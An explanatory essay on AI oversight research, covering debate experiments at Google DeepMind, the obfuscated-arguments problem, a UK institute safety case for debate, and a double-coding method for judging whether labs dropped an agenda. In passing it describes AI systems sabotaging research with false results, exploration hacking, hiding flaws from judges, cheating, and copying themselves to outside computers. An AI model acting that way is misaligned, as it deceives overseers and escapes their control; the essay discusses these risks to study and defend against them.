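*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test at Google DeepMind, with language models as both debaters and judges. The test used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and each question had two possible answers. In three reading tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. In the other six tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these were text tasks on subjects such as math, logic and science, and one combined text with images.

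Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. The researchers compared debate with consultancy and with asking the judge for an answer directly. In the reading tasks, they also tested how well the judge did with the full article.

Debate gave more accurate results than consultancy in all the types of task. Kenton and colleagues regard consultancy as a weak competitor, however, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. It is more important to know whether debate helps the judge do better than it would alone:

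| Judge | Reading tasks with a hidden article | Other text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better than alone | Worse than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

In the reading tasks, debate gave most judges information they lacked, but every judge did best when it could read the article. In the other text tasks, only GPT-3.5 improved with debate. If debate had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time (p = 0.037). The study tested several judges and types of task, so one such result is weak evidence.

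The researchers also let a model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a lab would use debate in training. Judges in debates were much more likely than judges in consultancies to notice when the model had chosen the wrong answer, but somewhat less likely to believe it when it had chosen the right one.

Debate may be worth this trade-off even if it doesn't raise overall accuracy. In the text tasks without a hidden article, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. If debate lowered the judge's accuracy by 5 percentage points in those cases but raised it by 20 points in the other 16%, overall accuracy would fall by 1 point (0.84 × 5 − 0.16 × 20). But the judge would be less likely to reward the model's mistakes, which matters more if the judge's verdicts are used for training.

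An important limitation of the study is that the researchers prompted the models to debate but did not train them to. Earlier training that encourages honesty may also have made the models worse at defending wrong answers. A smaller 2024 experiment, cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, did train debaters and improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

Kenton and colleagues called their results "weakly promising". Weeks later, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) summarized them more negatively in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, although Rohin Shah had co-written the earlier study. They noted that debate should in theory help the judge nearly as much as reading the article, but it helped much less. They also found only limited evidence that better debaters make the judge much more accurate, which must be true for debate to work on future models. They thought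 the arguments were good but the judges were poor at evaluating them.

Later evidence supports this diagnosis. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested newer models on code and logic, and found that debate improved on the baselines once the judge was capable enough. The successful pairs included Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro debating with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. These judges were only slightly older or smaller than the debaters, so the results don't show that debate works across a large capability gap. But they make the 2024 results a poor reason to give up on debate.

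### From "scalable" to "amplified" oversight

Google DeepMind changed its vocabulary soon after the study. Kenton and colleagues put "scalable oversight" in their title in July 2024. That August, Shah and his co-authors used "amplified oversight" instead in their summary of the team's work. They wrote that the community often says "scalable oversight", but they wanted to make clear that their work does not necessarily involve supervising large numbers of situations, "as in monitoring". They also listed a subteam called "scalable oversight" in the same post, so both names were in use at once.

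The company's April 2025 safety plan placed this research under the heading "amplified oversight". The plan's goal is for a person's feedback on an output to be as good as if that person understood all the model's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit on the correct decision. Google DeepMind (2025) defined the term more simply for the public as being able to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad.

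The term covers AI critics, debate, recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, people combine answers to easier questions to produce a training signal for harder ones. The plan also discusses how to present AI assistance so that people neither ignore it nor trust it too much. It treats monitoring separately, as a defence against models that have turned out to be misaligned.

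This looks like relabelling, since researchers had previously called these methods scalable oversight and several of the people are the same.

The new label also covers some work that would fail the test for scalable oversight. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists a training method called MONA under amplified oversight. MONA removes a model's incentive to plan cheating over several steps, even if the overseer could not detect the cheating. The method may be useful, but it reduces the need for the overseer's help instead of providing more of it.

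### The obfuscated-arguments problem

A dishonest debater can break a false argument into many steps, only one of which is wrong, so that neither debater can find the error. The honest debater then can't show the judge where the argument fails, and the dishonest one may not be caught.

Debate relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which may not hold if the honest debater can't find the flaw in a long argument. If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, an honest debater who had to guess which one would be right only 1% of the time.

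In prover-estimator debate, a prover model makes a series of claims to support a conclusion. An estimator model estimates the probability that each claim is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. To object, the prover must identify an unreasonable estimate. It can't do this reliably if it has obscured an error so well that it can't find it either, so obfuscation puts the prover at a disadvantage.

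The solution works only when small changes in the estimates make little difference to the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent claims to be true. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, it is only about 37% likely. For questions this sensitive, the method gives no answer, which is safer than giving a false one. But debate would be of little use if many important questions were like this.

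Shah and Farquhar list prover-estimator debate among Google DeepMind's publications. Buhl and colleagues based their work at the UK institute on it before it was published. Debate research at the two institutions is evidently connected, and a count that credits each paper to one institution could miss this.

### The UK institute's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and is slightly better than people at it. They wanted to show that the AI would not sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

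In their plan, one copy of the AI answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run experiments for 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks, and return something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The company trains the AI through debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

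The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the AI close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An AI that plays this well makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the AI is in use.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The last claim requires a setting in which a few mistakes do little damage:

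maximum damage before retraining = largest loss from one decision × decisions before retraining

If the worst decision wastes three days of research and the AI makes 20 decisions before the company retrains it, the company loses at most 60 days of research. But if one decision could let the AI copy itself onto outside computers, even a very low error rate might be too high, so the plan keeps the data centre offline.

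Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Making one would require ruling out exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. They know of no reliable way to do this, though they list several early ideas. It would also require human judgments that reliably reward correct answers and a solution to obfuscated arguments. They acknowledge that debate has improved accuracy on tasks where debaters have more information than the judge, but not on tasks where they have little or no such advantage.

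*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally, including work from the institute. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have mostly used them to justify a finished system. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because its argument depends on how the company trains the model and where the company plans to use it. But the sketch is a plan for a hypothetical system, and no company has yet shown that it works.

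The sketch is good evidence that the debate agenda moved to another institution. Irving and his colleagues were working on debate's main theoretical weaknesses seven years after he proposed it at OpenAI.

### What labs have said about unpublished work

Debate research at AI companies is harder to follow. In an online discussion of OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of Superalignment, a reader suggested that interest in debate and related methods had waned outside OpenAI over the previous three years. The reader thought that obfuscated arguments might have made people less optimistic, or that outsiders might have left the subject to OpenAI and DeepMind because those labs were already working on it internally.

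Jan Leike answered that OpenAI planned to continue with these directions. He did not understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds, since he had never expected debate to scale indefinitely and did not think the problem would be a major obstacle for a while. He believed many people at DeepMind and Anthropic were still optimistic and had been running preliminary experiments. He guessed that the silence was because people had little interest in more toy tasks or trials without AI, and because language models were not yet good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. OpenAI had tried this "a little bit" in the early days of GPT-4.

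Christiano also replied that he considered obfuscated arguments a large part of what would stop debate from scaling indefinitely, but saw little sign that they were a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems. He thought it made sense for researchers outside the labs to give less attention to methods that break hard questions into easier ones, because such research benefits so much from scale. If others agreed, public interest could have fallen while work inside the labs continued.

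Leike was well placed to describe OpenAI's plans, but his account of the other labs was secondhand. Anthropic's own researchers are a better source on Anthropic. In the slides for *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) describes debate between AIs with a human moderator as "our primary scalable-oversight agenda".

The statements about unpublished or unfinished work establish different things:

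| Date | Lab | Statement | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Leike says his team tried to go beyond critiques with early GPT-4 | A small attempt had taken place |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Bowman presents debate as the primary agenda for scalable oversight | Work on debate existed and had priority |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Shah and colleagues are trying to train better judges and plan to train debaters next | Work on judges was under way, but debater training was only a plan |
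| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | The safety plan gives debate the most attention within amplified oversight | Debate was the preferred method |
| July 2026 | Google DeepMind | Shah and Farquhar say most of the team's effort goes into debate experiments not yet published | Debate was the team's main activity |

None of these statements gives the number of people involved. According to a 2024 reply in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the alignment and frontier safety teams had between 30 and 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The oversight researchers were one part of that group. "Most" of their effort could mean the equivalent of four full-time researchers if there were six of them, or eight or more if there were 15.

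The July 2026 statement also refers only to the oversight team, not to all of Google DeepMind's safety research. In 2024, Shah and his co-authors called amplified oversight one of their three "big bets". The 2026 summary did not include it in the opening highlights and described a greater focus on getting work into production. Debate may therefore have become a larger share of oversight research while that research shrank. But unpublished experiments are unlikely to appear in a list of highlights, so this omission is only a weak sign of decline.

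### Three explanations for silence

A lab may publish little on debate because the work has moved elsewhere, continues unpublished, or was stopped by the lab because of disappointing results.

The evidence best supports the view that debate research moved from OpenAI to other organizations. Irving continued it at DeepMind and the UK institute, and Leike left for Anthropic in 2024 to work on scalable oversight. OpenAI's later public work on AI critics and monitoring does not have two models argue before a judge. OpenAI could still have a private debate project, but Leike's 2023 statement predates the closure of his team in 2024, so it can't show that such a project continued.

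The July 2026 statement is strong evidence that debate work continued unpublished at Google DeepMind. The published oversight research that Shah and Farquhar describe includes theory and a study of how AI assistance affects people who check facts, but no new debate experiment. A count of empirical debate papers would therefore suggest that the company stopped running debate experiments after the 2024 study. According to its researchers, these experiments had taken up most of the oversight team's effort, "especially more recently". The company's stricter publication rules might explain some of the gap, but the experiments may also be unfinished.

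Google DeepMind's researchers responded to poor debate results by trying to train better judges. Given the mixed results and the obfuscated-arguments problem, it is reasonable to guess that any lab that ran debate experiments before 2025 was disappointed, but Google DeepMind's researchers have been open about dropping other work. In the 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar write that the interpretability team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, a tool for analyzing a model's internal workings, after mainly negative results. If the oversight team had dropped debate for the same reason, Shah and Farquhar would probably have said so there too.

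If disappointment played a part at OpenAI, Leike's comments suggest that weak models were a more likely cause than obfuscated arguments. Models have since improved, which weakens that reason for stopping, so a lab that stopped work on debate in 2023 could have resumed it without announcing it.

Anthropic is the hardest case to classify. Bowman's slides show that debate was a priority in 2023, but the company's best-known scalable-oversight project from 2026 studied weak-to-strong generalization. Anthropic may have changed methods or kept a debate project that it does not discuss. The outcome for debate there is "not established", because neither the slides nor the 2026 project shows whether that work continues.

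## Checking a claim of abandonment: counting the same work by label and by content

Government statisticians measure how much of a change in a count comes from new labels by classifying the same cases under both the old and new systems and comparing the totals. Outsiders can apply this standard method, called double coding, to a lab's published research.

### How statisticians corrected a false fall in pneumonia deaths

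Many countries record causes of death using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The United States used the ninth revision, ICD-9, through 1998 and switched to ICD-10 for deaths in 1999. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7%. Someone who saw only those two numbers might have mistaken the effect of the new classification for a major medical advance against pneumonia.

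Most of the drop in deaths attributed to pneumonia came from a change in coding rules. Pneumonia often kills people who already have another illness, such as heart disease or cancer. Under ICD-10, coders treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than they did under ICD-9, so they more often record the other illness as the underlying cause of death.

Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect of the switch. They took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, and classified each under both revisions. For each cause of death, they calculated a comparability ratio:

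comparability ratio = deaths under the new classification ÷ deaths under the old classification

For influenza and pneumonia, the ratio was 50,526 ÷ 72,371, or 0.6982. Multiplying the 1998 figure by this ratio gives 64,144, an estimate of how many deaths coders would have assigned to these causes that year under ICD-10. The fall from 64,144 to 63,686 is 0.7%, so nearly all of the apparent decline was relabelling.

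These ratios can go out of date, a limit that also matters for AI labs. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.55 when calculated from 1996 deaths, but doctors were increasingly reporting dementia in terms that only ICD-10 counts as Alzheimer's. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio was at least 1.69 by 1998 and could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999.

A ratio of 1 can also result from changes that cancel out. Kidney cancer accounted for 9,521 deaths under both revisions, but these may not have been the same deaths.

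Small coding decisions can also matter a great deal. The ratio for motor vehicle accidents was 0.85 at first, because ICD-10 did not let coders assume that a vehicle in a road accident had a motor. After American officials allowed that assumption for accidents on a highway or road, the ratio rose to 0.98.

### Applying the method to a lab

For a lab, the two classifications are the label on a piece of work and its content. The procedure has six steps:

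1. Choose the lab, the agenda and the dates before counting anything. Write down the test for what belongs to the agenda, with rulings on borderline cases.
2. Collect papers, blog posts and relevant sections of system cards from both periods, using the same sources for each. Combine items that report the same project.
3. Code each output by label, using a mechanical rule such as whether a phrase appears in the title, abstract or team name.
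4. Remove the title, authors, team and blog category, and black out the agenda's name in the text. Then have coders apply the three-part test for scalable oversight to what remains.
5. Have two people do the coding by content separately, and report how often they agree.
6. Compare the label counts and the content counts before and after the reorganization.

Step 4 is imperfect because a coder who follows the field may recognize a famous paper without its title. A coder from another branch of machine learning would be less likely to recognize it.

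Suppose an analyst does this for an invented lab and gets these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the label | 30 | 12 |
| Outputs that pass the test | 24 | 20 |
| Pass the test and have the label | 22 | 9 |
| Pass the test without the label | 2 | 11 |
| Have the label but fail the test | 8 | 3 |
| Visibility (share of passing outputs with the label) | 92% | 45% |
| Comparability ratio (passing outputs ÷ labelled outputs) | 0.80 | 1.67 |

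The count by label falls by 60%, while the count by content falls by 17%. Most of the apparent decline comes from the lab's new vocabulary, although the lab also published somewhat less work on the agenda.

The analyst has to code both periods because labs keep changing their labels. Applying the earlier period's ratio to the later period would give an estimate of about 10 outputs (12 × 0.80), half the true number. The Alzheimer's ratio has the same problem in a milder form.

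Two coders will sometimes disagree, and the size of their disagreement limits what the count can show. Suppose they classify 40 outputs. Both accept 10, both reject 24 and they disagree about 6, with each coder accepting 3 of those. They agree 85% of the time, but two people guessing at the same rates would agree about 56% of the time. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

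Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or 0.66, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is reasonable for a judgment of this kind, but the true count could still be anywhere from 10 to 16, so a difference of two or three outputs between periods is weak evidence of a real change.

A language model could do much of the first coding, but the cases that are hard for it to code may not be random. The software that Anderson and colleagues used rejected about 20% of the death records, often because the cause was rare or the wording unfamiliar. They had time to code only 13,703 of these by hand. They judged that leaving out the rest was unlikely to cause serious bias, and gave no ratio for causes that the sample covered poorly. At a lab, unfamiliar wording is probably most common in the newest work, so leaving out the difficult cases could make an agenda appear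 to decline.

Double coding corrects for labels, but it cannot reveal unpublished work. Doctors and officials file a certificate for almost every death, while labs choose which research to release. Coding published papers would never count Google DeepMind's unpublished debate experiments, for example. A lower content count therefore shows that a lab has published less on the agenda, but an analyst needs evidence about the lab's release rules or staff to conclude that it has done less work on it.

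### A demonstration on eight OpenAI outputs

The eight outputs below illustrate the method. They are not a sample of OpenAI's research, and one person coded them knowing their labels, so they do not meet the standards in steps 4 and 5. The two papers that appeared shortly after OpenAI closed Superalignment count as "before", because a team that had worked in Superalignment wrote them.

| Output | Label | Overseer weaker or less informed? | Overseer gets help? | Meant to scale? | Result |
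|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization (December 2023) | Superalignment | Yes | No | Yes | Separate line: weak-to-strong |
| CriticGPT (June 2024) | Superalignment scalable oversight team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Prover-verifier games (July 2024) | Superalignment Games team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Monitoring a reasoning model for cheating (March 2025) | No alignment team or blog | Yes | Information only | Yes | Separate line: monitoring |
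| Tests of monitorability (December 2025) | No alignment team or blog | Yes | Information only | Yes | Separate line: monitoring |
| Code reviewer (December 2025) | Alignment Research Blog | Yes, for AI-written code | Yes | Yes, as a secondary aim | Passes |
| LASER (December 2025 or later) | Alignment Research Blog | Not established | Yes | Not established | Does not pass |
| Monitoring of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No alignment team or blog | Yes, for human reviewers | Information only | Yes | Separate line: monitoring |

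LASER, by contrast, would count by label but probably not by content. OpenAI presents it as a way to evaluate model safety more efficiently by finding the most valuable data to examine. That helps evaluators, but it would be just as useful for a model weaker than they are.

The answer depends heavily on what the analyst counts:

| Way of counting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Label includes "Superalignment" | 3 | 0 |
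| Label includes "alignment" in any form | 3 | 2 |
| Passes the test | 2 | 1 |
| Passes the test or is monitoring | 2 | 4 |
| Any of the three lines | 3 | 4 |

The same eight outputs could support a headline about a total collapse, a fall by half or a doubling. The first would be the worst, because OpenAI could not credit new work to a team it had closed. That label also has no comparability ratio in the later period, because calculating one would require dividing by zero. When a label disappears completely, the analyst can only count by content.

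The other differences are too small to support any conclusion about OpenAI's effort. The earlier outputs appeared over 8 months and the later ones over at least 19, so the totals can't be compared as if they were rates. One more AI critic in the later period would have erased the fall by half. A more reliable study would include everything OpenAI published in two periods of equal length.

The count would also need rules for several kinds of work that the table leaves out. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI listed research on training agents to report their own misbehavior. Like monitoring, these reports alert overseers to things they might otherwise have missed, but they don't help overseers judge a difficult answer. Counting this work with critics in one period and with monitoring in the other would show a change that hadn't happened.

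### Whether anyone could ever show that a lab had abandoned an agenda

The most serious objection to counting by content is that it makes abandonment impossible to prove. Labs that sell AI models will always do some work to check their outputs. A sympathetic analyst could call any of that work a continuation of the old agenda, and could explain a lack of published work by saying the lab is working in secret.

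The answer is to write down what would count as stopping before looking at the results. For example, an analyst could decide that a lab has stopped work on scalable oversight if all of the following are true for two years, beginning six months after a reorganization:

- the lab publishes nothing that passes the three-part test, not counting monitoring or weak-to-strong generalization;
- no current employee publicly describes such work as their own;
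- the lab does not name a current project when the analyst asks for one.

The six months allow for publication delays. The last condition lets the lab mention unpublished work, but the lab has to name a project, not just say that it takes safety seriously. If the lab publishes nothing and refuses to answer, the verdict is "no public evidence of continuation", which doesn't prove that the work stopped but doesn't support "continued" either.

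This rule could lead to either verdict. For Superalignment, the two years began in November 2024. The code reviewer, which appeared in December 2025, passes the test, so by this rule OpenAI has not stopped. If OpenAI had published only its research on monitoring, the first condition would have pointed to abandonment. A rule written in 2026 is a poor test of events that began in 2024, because its author already knows most of what happened. It would be fairer to set the rule now for OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety and research, and apply it to what the company does between January 2027 and January 2029.

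The test's third condition needs particular care, because researchers can easily add a sentence about superhuman AI to a paper on an ordinary product. Coders could require the researchers to have tested their method at more than one capability gap between overseer and system. The prover-verifier experiments would pass this stricter version because they used verifiers of several sizes.

A definition can also be too narrow. If only debate counted as scalable oversight, a lab that moved all its researchers from debate to AI critics would seem to have abandoned the agenda. An analyst can guard against both errors by reporting results under both a narrow and a broad definition. If the results differ, the conclusion depends on the definition, as the ratio for motor vehicle accidents did.

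Even a good stopping rule will miss changes of purpose, so the analyst should record the purpose of each output separately. A lab might keep 20 people on AI critics but move them from preparing for future systems to working only on current products. This narrows the purpose without reducing the effort. Another lab might cut the group from 20 to 5 and leave its purpose unchanged. Calling both cases just "narrowed" would hide whether purpose or staffing had changed.

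The code reviewer shows why people classifying the work need to read the whole output before they record its purpose. Trębacz and colleagues begin with the risk that AI-written code will contain serious flaws, "whether accidentally or intentionally", and argue that developers cannot assume the systems writing it are trustworthy. Someone who read only their remark about not preparing for a distant future might record a purely commercial aim. A fair entry would be "mainly current products, including protection against untrustworthy AI", which is narrower than Superalignment's purpose but wider than ordinary quality control.

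Abandonment is also easier to show when a lab has stated its agenda. Arb Research's 2025 review of the field lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" and adds that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, offers personal views. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable and safe, and pointed to a web page about its approach. Both could be right if the page describes general principles rather than specific research that OpenAI intends to do. Superalignment's five lines of work and four-year deadline gave outsiders something much more definite to check.

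### Which evidence best separates relabelling from decline

A piece of evidence is useful if it would look different depending on whether a lab had only renamed the work or had really cut it. By that standard, the common kinds of evidence rank as follows, from best to worst:

| Evidence | If the lab only renamed the work | If the work declined | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute and staff by agenda | Stay the same | Fall | Labs rarely disclose them |
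| 2. Named project owners | The lab can name the owner or a successor | The lab may have nobody to name | An owner may have very few staff |
| 3. Continuing authors | Most still work on the subject | More leave or change subject | Misses new recruits |
| 4. Stated lineage | Later work often cites the earlier work | Fewer successors appear | Does not show how much work there is |
| 5. Paper counts | Stay the same if coded by content | Fall after a delay | Depend on what the lab releases |
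| 6. Team names | Change | Often change too | Hardly distinguish the two cases |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking matters. Suppose an analyst initially thinks relabelling and decline are equally likely. If labs close the named team in 80% of declines and 80% of relabellings, news of a closure should not change those odds. Now suppose compute for the agenda falls by half in 70% of declines but only 5% of relabellings. Learning of such a fall makes decline 14 times as likely as relabelling (0.70 ÷ 0.05), a probability of about 93%.

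Figures for staff and compute are the best evidence, but they can mislead if the lab changes which projects it counts. A company that counted only staff working on debate and critics one year, then added all its monitoring staff the next, could report growth without hiring anyone. The figures are therefore most useful when the lab says which projects they include.

Named owners rank above authors because an owner can answer questions about current work, while an author list shows who worked on a project that may have ended. A lab that exaggerates an owner's importance takes some risk, because colleagues and former employees would know whether the project had ten people or one.

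An acknowledged debt to earlier work is stronger evidence of an idea's origins than the lack of one. The code reviewer's developers acknowledged their debt to CriticGPT, but researchers often don't explain where an idea came from. The lack of a similar statement about OpenAI's reported "universal verifier" is therefore weak evidence about its origins.

Paper counts would rank higher as evidence if labs released all their work, but they would still lag behind the work. An analyst should also count a team's closing, news stories about the closing and a shorter list of safety teams on the company's website as one sign of decline, because all three reflect the same event.

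### What outside trackers have learned about staffing

The best evidence on the list is also the hardest to get. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe every team that focused mainly on technical safety research, giving scalable oversight as its first example topic. It asked for each team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time technical staff, with each person counted only once. It also asked companies to distinguish work on the immediate safety of products from more fundamental research, which would have helped identify changes of purpose.

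Five of the nine companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The five that did gave little information about staffing:

| Company | Teams named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight subteams and projects under two leaders | No number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number |
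| Meta | A preparedness, red teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | No number |
| Z.ai | Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety | "10+" |
| Google DeepMind | No answer appears in the published table | No number |

The only number came from Z.ai, a Chinese company, and it is a minimum for a team that does not do the research at issue here. No company provided a figure that would show whether its work on scalable oversight had grown or shrunk.

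OpenAI's answer shows how little can be learned from names. None of the eight entries is called "scalable oversight". "Safety oversight & control", "Automating Alignment" and "Alignment evaluations" could each include some of that work, but the answer does not describe what any of them do. The list also went out of date quickly. It named Johannes Heidecke as one of the two leaders and Preparedness as one of the subteams, shortly before he left and the dispute over Preparedness began.

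The institute's December 2025 edition had a survey section with the same title, "Safety Practices, Frameworks, and Teams". If companies gave staff numbers in every edition, outsiders could compare the numbers from before and after a reorganization. The comparison would be more useful if the institute also asked how many staff work on each method, such as debate, critics and monitoring. Ranges would be enough, since a fall from "11–20" people to "1–5" would be informative without revealing much to competitors.

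*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, estimates staff by agenda for the whole field, but not for each lab. Its estimate for weak-to-strong generalization is between 2 and 20 full-time staff, so the true number could fall from 18 to 3 and still be within that range. Arb Research used only public information, and warns that this makes its estimates "off by some additional unknown factor".

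The review's lists of published work have a similar problem with labels. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* is listed under weak-to-strong generalization. That may be reasonable, but an analyst who searched for "scalable oversight" would classify the paper differently from one who used the review's categories. The review lists 17 outputs for chain-of-thought monitoring, 6 for debate and 4 for weak-to-strong generalization. Monitoring therefore appears to have been the most active of the three in 2025, although papers on it may also be quicker to write.

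Anyone who uses such lists should open the original outputs. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* covers research by the company AE Studio, and a reader from the company commented that three of the listed titles appeared to be invented, although their links were correct. If so, anyone coding by title alone would have classified papers that do not exist.

Other estimates are even less precise. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that, by her rough estimate, the people working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Zico Kolter's court testimony put the safety staff at OpenAI alone at about 200, which would often be enough to fill most of the seats on such a flight. Whether the two figures conflict depends on whom each includes.

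Which organizations a count includes can also change its total. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that he or she saw no reason to include Google DeepMind but leave out the safety and governance teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. The author agreed to add more labs to the list of organizations doing non-technical work, and explained that he had guessed what fraction of each organization's staff worked on AI safety. Adding those labs would raise the total even if nobody had been hired.

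Labs have some legitimate reasons to withhold these numbers. Competitors could use them to guess a company's plans, and many researchers split their time between projects. But a lab could give the figures in confidence to an outside auditor, who would check that the definitions had stayed the same and publish only whether effort on each agenda had risen, fallen or stayed about level.
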